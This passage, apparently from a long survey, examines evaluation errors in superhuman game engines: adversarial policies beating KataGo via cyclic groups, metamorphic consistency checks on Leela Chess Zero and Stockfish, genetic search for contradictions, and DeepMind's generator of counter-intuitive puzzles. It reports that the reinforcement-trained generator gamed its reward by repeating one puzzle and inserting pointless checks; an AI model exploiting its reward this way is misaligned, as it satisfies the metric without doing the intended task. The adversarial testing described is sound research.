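The third defence was the transformer engine that had shown convolution wasn't the only cause of the weakness. Its 16-layer vision transformer trained for 563 GPU-days, using only its own self-play games and no seeded positions. *Vision transformer* puts the engine just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 visits, and the engine won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, mostly by making small groups inside the loop on crowded boards. The engine also misjudged loops on boards as small as 11 by 11. The adversary's total training took more than four times as much computation as the engine's, which weakens the result as a measure of how easy the engine is to beat, though the engine still made the mistakes.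 Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo itself has since changed to transformers. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes to version 1.16.5, describes experimental support for training them in May 2026, when the playing program couldn't yet run them. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, let the playing program run them. The developers describe transformers as generally much stronger than the older networks for the same amount of computation. The main training run began using them for self-play in August. By November, after the release of version 1.18, the strongest network listed on KataGo's training site was a transformer called kata1-tf3-b11c768.

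There is little information on how these networks handle the old weaknesses. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells game analysis, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" after the change. It gives no figures and doesn't mention loops.

The release notes from mid-2024 to May 2026 don't mention cyclic or gift positions, and neither does the training site. Wu may still be using them, since the notes mostly cover the program and he discussed the seeded positions in chats and forums. In June 2025 the developers fixed a bug in a tool that converts opening books into starting positions for training, so they were still maintaining the method then. The new network also belongs to the same training run that has included seeded games since 2022. The published notes don't show whether anyone added new cyclic positions in 2025 or 2026, or what share of the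 games now starts from them.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the 2026 networks on either kind of position. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues isn't a substitute, because their transformer was weaker and had no seeded training. The new networks probably evaluate loops better than those of 2024, because the mixed network of Ju and colleagues made smaller errors on loops than a purely convolutional one. But the new networks probably still have exploitable weaknesses, because every seeded KataGo network that researchers attacked with a newly trained cyclic adversary lost a large share of its games at 4,096 visits.

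A more informative test than running the old adversaries against the new networks would be to give the networks varied positions with cyclic groups, each paired with a nearly identical position in which the group's fate is different, and record how many visits they need to tell the two apart. Games against the old adversaries would not show whether the weakness is fixed, because KataGo had already learned to beat the original adversary by 2023 and still lost to its successors.

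## Pairs of chess positions that must have the same value

For each of the Go mistakes described so far, someone had to establish the right answer by reading out a ladder, running a stronger examiner or letting an adversary capture the group. In chess, some mistakes can be found without knowing the right answer, because the rules give certain different-looking positions the same value. An engine that rates two such positions differently must be wrong about at least one.

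In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea to test Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish. Software testers call the method metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance.

The size of a contradiction also puts a minimum on the error. Suppose an engine gives the values f₁ and f₂ to two positions that share a true value v. Then

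|f₁ − v| + |f₂ − v| ≥ |f₁ − f₂|,

so at least one of the two estimates is off by half the difference or more. On Leela's scale from −1 to 1, a difference of 0.5 means an error of at least 0.25, whatever v is.

### The four checks

Fluri and colleagues tested four rules:

- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning. Leela scores each position for the player to move, so the scores before and after should be exact opposites.
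- Board rotation or reflection: only pawns and castling give a chessboard a direction. Without them, turning the board by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflecting it across a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line, leaves the value unchanged.
- Colour mirroring: White gets Black's set-up and Black gets White's, and the other side is now to move. This works for any position, provided the castling rights change hands too.
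- Recommended move: the value should stay about the same after the engine plays the move it considers best.

The diagram shows an invented example of colour mirroring, with capital letters for White's pieces. On the left, White is to move and can give checkmate by capturing the rook with the queen. On the right, Black is to move and can do the same.

```
. . . r . . k .      . . . q . . k .
. . . . . p p p      . . . . . p p p
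. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .
. . . . . P P P      . . . . . P P P
. . . Q . . K .      . . . R . . K .
```

The recommended-move rule is looser than the others. An engine's estimate of 0.3 reflects uncertainty, since the true result is a win, a draw or a loss, and the estimate has to reach one of these values by the end of the game. If N half-moves remain (a half-move is one player's turn), Fluri and colleagues expect the estimate to drift by about 1/N at each one. With 50 half-moves left, this is only 0.02, so they ignore differences of that size.

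### Leela's results with 400 nodes

Fluri and colleagues tested version 0.29 of Leela with 400 nodes per evaluation. They turned off parallel search so that repeated runs would give practically the same numbers. Leela is probably superhuman even with so little search, though some chess players have questioned this. A rough estimate put a 2021 version at about 3,000 Elo with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000, and no human has ever reached 2,900.

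The team used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games in the Caissabase database for three of the checks. The rotation and reflection checks needed boards without pawns, which are rare in such games, so the team generated 200,000 of them at random. Each board had eight pieces, with the same four, including a king, on each side. The table shows how often Leela's two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

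| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Colour mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Leela was usually consistent, and large contradictions were rare. The 0.09% in the top row is about 180 of 200,000 boards. Turning or mirroring a position changed Leela's estimate of the player's winning chance by up to 69 percentage points.

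The rows are measured slightly differently. For rotation and reflection, the team compared each board with seven transformed copies and recorded the largest difference, so the engine had seven chances to fail on each board but only one on each mirrored position. This probably explains part of the gap between the top and bottom rows.

Leela's design probably explains much of the rest. AlphaZero-style chess networks usually receive the board from the point of view of the player to move, so a position and its colour mirror produce almost the same input, while a rotated board produces a completely different one.

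The forced-move failures are more surprising. When only one move is legal, every node after the first in the search follows that move, so the searches before and after the move should cover almost the same tree. Fluri and colleagues don't trace the cause. Recommended moves probably fail more often because the search before the move also examines the alternatives, which leaves fewer nodes for testing the recommended one.

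### A master game in which Leela recommended a blunder

In one of the master-level games, Leela recommended that Black move a rook to e8 and estimated Black's winning chance at 68%. After the move, the estimate dropped to 0% because White could now checkmate.

Leela's score for a position is its score for the best move, so the 68% was already an estimate of what would happen after Re8. Both numbers therefore describe the same position, and White's chance to mate shows that the 68% was wrong. Fluri and colleagues call Re8 a blunder, but that is strictly true only if Black had another move that wouldn't have lost, which the check can't establish.

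A low prior for White's best reply could produce this pattern. By the earlier rough calculation, a 400-node search tries a move that looks 0.3 worse than the favourite only if its prior is at least 1.5%. The reply needs a higher prior when the search starts before Black's move, because only some of the 400 nodes go through Re8, whereas all of them go to White's replies once Black has moved.

The size of the contradiction also suggests how much search would remove it. Leela works out a winning probability w from its value q and the probability of a draw d:

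w = ½ (q + 1 − d), so q = 2w − 1 + d.

With w at 0.68, q was at least 0.36 for Black. If White can force mate, q after the move should be close to −1, a difference of about 1.36 or more. When Fluri and colleagues gave Leela 1,600 nodes, no recommended move in their master-game positions had a difference above 0.75. If they used the same positions, this contradiction disappeared when Leela searched four times as many nodes.

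### How failures fall with more search

The team repeated the recommended-move check with search sizes from one node, which means the network alone, to 3,200.

| Nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | < 0.01% | 0% |
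| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | < 0.01% | 0% |

Fluri and colleagues conclude that search improves consistency only slowly. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the failures above 0.05 to a third and those above 0.25 by a factor of about 6.6. The points lie close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, a tenfold cut would take about 80 times as much search for differences above 0.05, but only about 13 times as much for those above 0.25. Their conclusion therefore fits the small differences much better than the large ones. Some small differences should remain however much the engine searches, because they include the normal drift in evaluation as a game moves towards its result.

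Extra search helped less on the rotated boards. With four times as many nodes, the share with a difference above 0.25 fell only from 0.6% to 0.4%, although the 0.4% figure comes from a smaller sample of 50,000 boards.

### Breeding boards with a genetic algorithm

Random sampling wastes most of its effort on boards that Leela handles well. The team therefore wrote a genetic algorithm, which keeps the boards with the largest contradictions and alters them in the hope of producing worse ones. It needs only Leela's evaluations, not the inside of its network. Evolution of this kind can also breed chess puzzles. The algorithm worked as follows:

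1. Generate 1,000 random pawnless boards.
2. Evaluate each board and its copy turned by 180 degrees. The difference between the two values is the board's fitness.
3. Choose parents by tournament selection with 10% of the population. In its usual form, this means drawing boards at random and keeping the fittest of them.
4. Pair the parents at random and swap pieces between the two boards. If both sides have a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the knights can change places with the bishops. Both sides still have equal material on each board.
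5. Change each new board slightly with a randomly chosen mutation. The mutation may move a piece to an adjacent or a random empty square, play a legal move that captures nothing, or change whose turn it is. It may also turn or reflect the whole board, or replace one type of piece with another for both sides.
6. Repeat for 20 generations, or stop early if a stopping rule applies, then start again with 1,000 new boards. The run ends after 50,000 boards.

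Fluri and colleagues ran the algorithm three times with 1,600 nodes per evaluation and compared it with a random sample of the same size.

| Difference above | Random | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
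| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | < 0.01% | 0% |

The algorithm found many more large contradictions than the random sample did, which is what its fitness measure rewards. The paper reports up to a ninefold improvement. That matches the first run at the 0.75 level, where the algorithm found about 45 boards (0.09%) and the random sample contained about five (0.01%). The second run found about 100 such boards and also a difference above 1, which the random sample never did.

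At the 0.05 level, however, all three runs found far fewer failures than random sampling, and at 0.1 they found about the same number. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the algorithm tested only the 180-degree turn. If the random sample used all seven transformations, as in the main test, each of its boards had more chances to show a small difference.

The count may also exaggerate how many separate weaknesses the algorithm found. If each generation adds 1,000 boards, a run of 50,000 can complete at most two and a half cycles, and the boards within a cycle descend from one another. A hundred failures could therefore be variations on a few positions. Random sampling is less efficient, but its percentages, unlike the algorithm's, estimate how common failures are among boards of this type.

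### Stockfish

Stockfish 15.1 also failed all four checks. To match its search to Leela's at 400 nodes, the team adjusted Stockfish's limit until the two were evenly matched over at least 1,000 games. Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions per move with its neural network (NNUE) and about 4.1 million with its older hand-written evaluation, although another passage in the paper gives 1.4 million for the latter. The team also ran the hand-written version with only 81,000 positions. The table shows the share of pairs with a difference above 0.5.

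| Check | NNUE, 81,000 | Hand-written, 4.1 million | Hand-written, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Colour mirroring | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Forced move | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Rotation or reflection | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

These figures are much higher than Leela's, but they don't show that Stockfish is less consistent. Stockfish reports its score in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), which the team converted to Leela's scale using Stockfish's own formula for winning chances. That formula gives exactly 1 or −1 once the advantage is large enough, whereas Leela gives those values only when it has found a forced checkmate. The same disagreement about a position can therefore look bigger in Stockfish's converted scores.

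The three Stockfish columns are easier to compare with each other. Stockfish with its hand-written evaluation was more consistent than with NNUE when it searched about 50 times as many positions, but not when it searched the same number. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that search matters more for consistency than a good evaluation does. Repeating the comparison requires an older version of Stockfish, because the developers removed the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1.

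### Why turning the board changes Stockfish's answer

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, had run similar tests on Stockfish 15. They used more than 40,000 positions and found contradictions for every rule they tried. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, then repeated the work and got much the same results. But they objected that many of the positions were random boards, endings or checkmate problems, and that Stockfish searched only to a depth of 10 half-moves. Four titled players they interviewed all said that this depth was too shallow for any purpose.

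The failure rate depended on both the choice of positions and the search depth. The loosest test in the study counts a colour-mirrored pair as a failure only if the scores differ by more than a pawn and, when they favour the same player, one is more than three times the other. At depth 10, about 10% of the original pairs failed, but the share was close to 1% when Martin and colleagues kept only positions from real games. At depth 20, it fell to zero for the real-game positions over a wide range of thresholds, but colour-mirroring failures became more common on the full original collection. Stockfish 16 gave broadly similar results.

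In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at a search depth of 20. On the mirrored board, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns, although the two scores should have been equal. The scores were close at depths 19 and 21, and they stayed close from depth 25 onward. Martin and colleagues then let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, with no depth limit. The contradictions eventually stopped in every case.

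They also found that the contradictions arise from the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. That order depends on the squares, so it changes when the board is transformed. How deeply Stockfish searches a move depends partly on its place in the list, so a different order can lead it to examine different lines.

To test this, Martin and colleagues changed Stockfish's code to list moves in matching order on both boards. At depth 10, this eliminated about 95% of the colour-mirroring differences on random positions and 64% of those on positions from the Lichess server. At depth 20, it eliminated only 10% and 5% respectively, though it brought about half of the differences below 0.4 pawns. Many of the largest remaining differences came from positions where Stockfish had found a checkmate on one board but not the other.

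Martin and colleagues conclude that the contradictions are a feature of the search, not a bug, because enforcing a matching order would slow Stockfish down without making it stronger. That is a sensible reason for the developers to leave the code alone, but at least one evaluation in each contradictory pair is still wrong.

Given these results, most of the contradictions that Fluri and colleagues found in Stockfish's evaluations of real positions would probably disappear in an ordinary analysis, which searches far more than 81,000 positions. At the speed it reached in DeepMind's published matches, Stockfish would search that many in little more than a thousandth of a second.

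### How natural the failing positions are

The highest failure rate in Leela's main test, 0.09%, comes from the least natural positions, random pawnless boards with eight pieces. These boards are legal, but hardly any game reaches one, and the pieces may stand where no player would put them. The genetic algorithm used the same kind of board, so its results show that directed search can find rare contradictions, but not that it can find them in positions people play.

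The master-game positions are better evidence about practical play. Leela's value changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in about 120 of these 400,000 positions. An engine that faced 40 similar positions per game would meet such a contradiction in roughly one game in a hundred. Most of these contradictions might do no harm, because the engine may play a good move despite a bad estimate.

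The choice of eight pieces was also unfortunate, because complete endgame tables cover only up to seven. With six pieces per board, the tables could have shown which of the two evaluations was wrong.

### Errors that are the same on both boards

An engine that makes the same mistake on both boards passes every check. For example, an engine that overrated its extra material in a locked position, as Rybka did against Nakamura, would also overrate it on the mirrored board and after each harmless move. In Go, a version of the recommended-move check would have caught many of KataGo's mistakes with cyclic groups only when KataGo's estimate finally dropped sharply. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that passing the checks doesn't show that an evaluation is right.

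Grupen and colleagues could measure consistency and correctness separately because they trained AlphaZero on small games with known solutions: tic-tac-toe, a 4 by 4 version of it, and Connect Four. In tic-tac-toe they checked every legal position. The value network sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a won position, and its errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. It also evaluated rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copies of the same position differently. The contradictions between policy and value mentioned earlier can arise because AlphaZero's training penalises policy errors and value errors separately and never requires the two to agree.

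To find such errors in the larger games, Grupen and colleagues had the program play itself 100,000 times, always choosing the move that its search ranked lowest. This led to rarely explored parts of the game and revealed 10,241 badly evaluated endgame positions in 4 by 4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average squared errors on these positions were 2.63 and 2.36 respectively, where 4 is the error for predicting a certain loss in a won position.

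They reduced these errors by changing training in two ways. The program sometimes chose its move with the value network instead of the search. For each position, it also trained on the symmetric copy whose estimated value differed most from the original's. These changes cut the two average errors to 1.20 and 1.29.

The study's measure of disagreement between policy and value can report disagreement even when both are correct, though. It turns the values of the available moves into probabilities with a formula that never makes one move more than about 7.4 times as likely as another. If one move wins and four lose, even a perfect value network gives the winning move only 65%, so a policy that correctly gives it 100% counts as partly in disagreement. This may be why a version of AlphaZero trained from random starting positions had very accurate values but scored worse on agreement than the ordinary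 version. The networks were also tiny, so the study is only indirect evidence about Leela.

### Language models on transformed boards

Fluri and colleagues also used consistency checks outside chess. They asked GPT-4 for the probability that a future event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it wouldn't. In 10.9% of 175 such pairs, the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

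Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used the chess symmetries to test six language models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the models to evaluate 500 pawnless boards before and after a 180-degree rotation. Because Stockfish's own scores for the two versions can differ, they used only boards on which the difference was at most 80 centipawns. The best model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other, about the value of a knight, for 10.6% of the pairs, and the worst model's were for 1.6%.

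These failures differ in kind from Leela's because the models read each position as a line of text and often misread the rotated one. Across the six models, 1,324 answers described a legal rotated position as illegal or impossible, 818 of them on the grounds that one side had more than one king.

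## Chess problems that engines solve only after deep search

Most of the contradictions between Stockfish's evaluations disappeared when it searched longer, and many of its bad moves do too. In some chess problems, an engine chooses the wrong move at first and finds the right one after a deeper search. These temporary errors can make the engine lose a game if it has to move too soon, but they don't show that it is unable to evaluate the position.

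### Plaskett's Puzzle

The best-known example is a study (a composed position with a set task) that Gijs van Breukelen made in 1970. It became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. In the diagram, capital letters are White's pieces and N is a knight. White is to move and win.

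```
. . . . . . . .
. . . P . . . k
n . . K . . . p
. . p . . . n .
. b . . . . N .
. . p . p . P .
. . . . . . . .
. . . B . . . .
```

The intended solution gives away almost everything White has:

1. The white knight checks from f6 and then from h5, which brings the black king to g6.
2. The bishop checks from c2. The black king takes the knight on h5, and White promotes the pawn to a queen.
3. A black knight attacks king and queen at once from f7 and then takes the queen. Meanwhile the white king walks to f5.
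4. White has only a bishop and a pawn left, but the black king has no free square, so any bishop check that Black can't block or answer with a capture is mate. Black twice promotes a pawn to a knight instead of a queen, because only a knight guards the square the bishop needs. The defences run out a few moves later.

Van Breukelen overlooked that Black can escape the mate by moving the king to g4 on the fourth move, although White still wins. Starting the black knight on h8 instead of g5 repairs the study.

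In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) tested Stockfish 14 on the original puzzle and the repaired version. In the 2021 preprint, Stockfish evaluated the original at −2.84 pawns at depth 30, a losing score for White, and at +3.99 at depth 39. The published paper averages five trials and gives −3.62 for the early evaluation. The winning move wasn't among Stockfish's top five. Stockfish solved the repaired puzzle at depth 37 in the preprint and at around depth 40 in the published paper.

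The preprint describes the mate as 30 half-moves deep, but the published figure of 29 is exact, since White mates on move fifteen, after Black has moved fourteen times. Stockfish can miss this mate even at a reported depth of 30, because it doesn't search every line that far. It prunes some continuations altogether and, as with the mirrored positions, searches moves late in its list less deeply. Maharaj and colleagues think the bishop check on move three comes near the end of the list, because it gives up a knight while other moves keep more material. As the reported depth increases, the shortened lines eventually become long enough to reach the mate.

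Two logs that a forum user posted in MikeGL and MikeB (2018), *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes*, show such an error from start to finish. McCain, a program derived from Stockfish, chose the right first move at depths 2 to 7, but only because Black defended badly in the line it calculated. It switched to another move at depth 8 and returned to the right one at depth 48, after 15 minutes and 28 billion positions. Another Stockfish derivative, from 2020, needed depth 59 and 374 billion positions, so a newer program doesn't always solve a given problem with less search.

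Leela failed on the repaired puzzle even after 60 million nodes. Of these, 92.4% went to a knight capture and only 0.36%, or about 216,000, to the winning knight check. The check's prior of 7.4% wasn't the main obstacle, because by the earlier rough calculation, a move with that prior gets its first visit within about 16 visits even if it looks 0.3 worse than the favourite. In its expected line, Leela followed the two knight checks by promoting the pawn to a knight instead of giving the bishop check, which suggests that the main obstacle came later.

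*Chess AI* reports that Leela found the mate with about 5.5 million nodes when the researchers played the first move for it, compared with 500 million for Stockfish. More search would therefore probably correct Leela's error too, but it might take very long. If the winning move kept getting 0.36% of the search, Leela would need about 1.5 billion nodes in total to spend 5.5 million on that move.

### How often a deep search is needed

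Composed studies are weak evidence of how engines perform in real games. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports the shallowest depth at which Stockfish 19 played the answer to each of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, which were taken from games between the site's users. Stockfish solved 7,748 of them at depth 1, and only 145 needed a depth between 10 and 30. It missed seven even at depth 30, but in six of these it had found a different checkmate.

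That leaves one possible failure in 10,000, but the collection is biased towards Stockfish because Lichess used Stockfish, with 40 million nodes, to work out the answers. A position that Stockfish still misjudged after that much search would be missing from the collection or have the wrong answer.

A search for striking evaluations at low depth will turn up many errors that deeper search corrects. In Chess960, a variant of chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) ranked these arrangements by Stockfish 17.1's evaluation. None of the three that looked best for White at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20 or beyond. At depth 40 the leaders were all close to +0.79 pawns, so the large advantages at depth 10 came mostly from the shallow search.

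### Measuring counter-intuitiveness

Researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, turned this kind of error into a target. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, wanted puzzles whose solutions surprise people, and used a shallow engine search as a stand-in for human intuition. They ran Stockfish for longer and longer, treated the result of the longest search as correct, and considered three measures:

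- the difference between the shallow and the deep evaluation
- the area under the curve of that difference as the search goes on
- the critical point, which is how much search Stockfish needs to reach its final answer.

They then looked for the combination of measures that best separated 39 positions they considered counter-intuitive from 45 they didn't. The version they chose was

score = 0.8 × critical depth − 0.1 × (material captured / 9).

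The captured material is the value, in pawns, of the piece that the solution's first move takes, so taking a queen lowers the score by 0.1. A position counted as counter-intuitive if it scored at least 0.1, so the critical depth is presumably rescaled. On 41 further examples, the score had an average precision of 0.74, where 1 means that every counter-intuitive position ranks above every other one and a random order would get roughly 0.5. Adding statistics from AlphaZero's search didn't improve the result.

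The paper defines critical depth in two ways, which give very different results for Plaskett's Puzzle. The main text describes it as the point where the evaluation becomes stable, but an appendix defines it as the depth at which Stockfish first picks the final move. In the McCain log, the critical depth is about 48 under the first definition and 2 under the second, so one of the hardest studies in chess would count as easy under the second.

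The measure also misses any error that persists in the longest search, just as Lan and colleagues' examiner missed the errors it shared with KataGo.

### Training a model to produce hard positions

Feng and colleagues first trained several generative models on about 4.4 million Lichess puzzles. One was a transformer with 200 million parameters that generates a position piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. A position qualified as a puzzle if it scored at least 0.1 and had a unique solution, meaning the best move's winning chances exceeded the second-best move's by at least 0.5.

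The team then trained the transformer further with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 for a qualifying position, 0 for any other legal position and −2 for an illegal one.

| Source of positions | Unique solution | Both criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lichess games | 4.3% | 0.03% |
| Lichess puzzles | 95.3% | 2.1% |
| Transformer, before reinforcement learning | 23.4% | 0.22% |
| Best of the other generative models | 27.8% | 0.40% |
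| Transformer, after reinforcement learning | about 20% | 2.5% |

The rate rose about elevenfold but ended only slightly above that of the Lichess puzzles. This comparison understates the change, because Lichess had already removed most positions without a unique solution. Among positions with a unique solution, about one in eight from the trained model were counter-intuitive, compared with about one in 45 from Lichess.

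At first, the model produced one qualifying puzzle over and over. When the team strengthened the incentive for variety, it crowded the board with pieces. Later it changed irrelevant pieces while keeping the same tactic. The team therefore rewarded only positions that differed enough from earlier ones in both the board and the solution. Boards with more pieces of any type than a game starts with received no reward. The team also penalised the model for moving far from what it had learned from real puzzles, and mixed about 100,000 good Lichess puzzles into the training.

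Some positions exploited the engine more directly by letting the defender give a series of pointless checks. Each check lengthens the line Stockfish must search, so it takes longer to find the solution even though the idea is no harder. A position can therefore score highly without containing a deep idea.

The model also produced positions that were hard for Stockfish but weren't attractive puzzles. Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) published a selection in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*. They suspect that the many pieces give Stockfish too many lines to examine, but they don't report how long it needed for each position. In the puzzle booklet, the developers say the web version of Stockfish often changed its evaluation after a few seconds, a delay that would rarely matter in a serious game.

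### Evolving positions instead

The DeepMind team also generated positions by mutation, much like the genetic search for contradictions in Leela's evaluations. Each run started from an ordinary chess position. In each round, the program added or removed pieces at random, or played a few random moves, and kept the boards that scored highest for counter-intuitiveness and uniqueness.

Mutation optimises the score directly and doesn't need a collection of puzzles to learn from, but the score doesn't favour positions that could come from a game. In one evolved puzzle, a white knight gives check on e7 and Black can capture it in five ways, but the correct move is to step away with the king. Feng and colleagues call another evolved board "chaotic and highly unrealistic".

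With few rounds and few mutations, though, the program produced puzzles that still resembled the ordinary positions it started from, while many rounds and more mutations made the boards much stranger. The team could have added a realism requirement to the score, but didn't for the puzzles it published. The paper gives no success rate for the evolved positions, so we can't tell which method finds more hard positions for the same amount of computation.

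### What experts thought of the realism

Eight strong players rated the realism of ten puzzles from each of four sources from 0 to 3. Puzzles from chess books averaged 2.74, a hand-picked booklet of generated puzzles 2.59, Lichess puzzles 2.53, and puzzles selected automatically from the trained model's output 2.28. The paper's discussion wrongly ranks the trained model's puzzles above the Lichess ones.

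The model's positions looked slightly less natural than positions from real games, but with eight raters the difference is uncertain. The book puzzles scored highest, and many such puzzles are compositions, so the players can't have been judging only whether a position came from a game. Evolved puzzles weren't rated as a separate group, so the ratings don't measure how much less realistic they are.

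The composer Amatzia Avni and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, all well-known chess writers, also reviewed the booklet. According to Veeriah and colleagues, they liked it overall but found some positions trivial and some unrealistic. Sadler prefers positions that could result from reasonable play by both sides, and loses interest if one side's pieces are clearly misplaced. Levitt thought one of the puzzles could easily have come from a real game.

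All three admired a position in which White leaves both rooks open to capture and then moves the queen back to the corner, where it supports a winning attack. Stockfish takes a moment to find the first move, but then evaluates it as the only one that wins.

### Unusual boards that cause little trouble

An unusual position isn't necessarily hard. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish 16's moves without search. They removed every training position with more pieces of a type than a game starts with, such as three white queens, or in which a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can occur in real games through pawn promotion.

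Mészáros and colleagues then gave the model 1,000 puzzles of the kind they had removed and 1,000 ordinary ones. It chose Stockfish 17's preferred move in 67.7% of the unusual puzzles and 70.5% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It completely solved 54.7% of the unusual puzzles and 58.8% of the ordinary ones. On unusual positions that weren't puzzles, it agreed with Stockfish only about 30% of the time, compared with 56% on ordinary positions. They attribute the lower agreement partly to the number of good moves available, since a player with an extra queen can often win in several ways.

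The model had more trouble with Chess960. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth of six in Chess960. Yet its Lichess ratings against humans were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers suspect that the human players were also relying on familiar patterns and memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches for a good move in the same way in both games.

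These ratings are around the average for Lichess players, so the experiment isn't evidence about superhuman engines. It also compares single moves in puzzles with whole games, in which small mistakes add up. But it shows that a board can look very different from the training data and still be easy. An extra queen changes the piece count but leaves familiar tactics intact. A Chess960 game has the usual pieces but may require unfamiliar plans from the start. Plaskett's Puzzle has thirteen ordinary pieces, but it is hard for Stockfish because the winning line gives up a knight and a queen long before the mate.

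## Chess fortresses and the Penrose positions

A deeper search corrects Stockfish on Plaskett's Puzzle because there is a mate to find. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break, however much extra material it has, so there is no win to find and the game should end in a draw. Engines often still give the stronger side a winning score, and they sometimes give up a real win to reach such a position.

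The position in the left-hand diagram comes from a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) includes it in a collection of positions that are hard for engines. Capital letters are White's pieces, and N is a knight. White is to move and should win.

```
. . k . . . . .      . . k . . . . .
. . p . . . . .      . . . . . . . .
. q . p . . . .      . p . p . . . .
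p P p P p . p p      p P p P p . . .
N . P . P p . .      . . P . P p . p
P . . . . P b P      P . . . . P b P
K Q . . . . P .      K . . Q . . . .
. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .
```

Hazai, playing Black, had offered the queen on b6, and Petrosian took it. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, give a line that leads from there to the right-hand diagram:

1. White's knight takes the queen, and Black's c-pawn takes the knight.
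2. White moves the h-pawn to h4, because otherwise Black would push a pawn there and draw. Black takes it with the g-pawn.
3. White's queen goes to d2. Black pushes the capturing pawn on to h3, White takes it with the g-pawn, and Black's last h-pawn moves up to h4.

White now has a queen against a bishop, but the pawns have locked the board. Black protects everything the queen can capture, and neither the queen nor the white king can get through, so Black can just move its king back and forth.

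According to Mark Dvoretsky's endgame manual, White could have won by not capturing the queen, and instead walking the king to a4, bringing the knight to b3 and winning the pawn on a5. Guid and Bratko report that the leading engines of the time all took the queen. If the manual's analysis is right, the capture turns a win into a draw, so the engines blundered as well as misjudging the fortress.

### Why more search helps so little

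A queen is worth about six pawns more than a bishop, and an advantage of that size nearly always wins. In the right-hand position, the search can't correct an estimate based on this advantage, because every sensible line it examines ends with the same material on the board.

The engine would have to search to the end of the game to recognise the draw by calculation alone. The game won't end by repetition for a long time, because White has many arrangements of king and queen to try, and an engine that scores itself as winning will avoid repeating. The fifty-move rule forces a draw only after 100 half-moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a search 40 half-moves deep doesn't reach that draw until 60 of them have been played. White can also restart the count once by pushing the a-pawn.

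A person doesn't need to count moves, because if the pawns can't move and the queen can't get past them, it makes no difference whether White has 50 moves or 5,000.

*Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a LessWrong post, gives another blocked position, in which White has extra rooks that can't do anything. Stockfish rated White as winning until the fifty-move draw was close enough for its search to reach.

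### A flat evaluation as a warning sign

Guid and Bratko proposed a way to detect fortresses with an ordinary engine. In a won position, a deeper search should bring the engine closer to promotion, further captures or mate, so its score should rise with depth. In a fortress, the score stays the same. Several moves also tend to get nearly the same score, since none of them makes progress.

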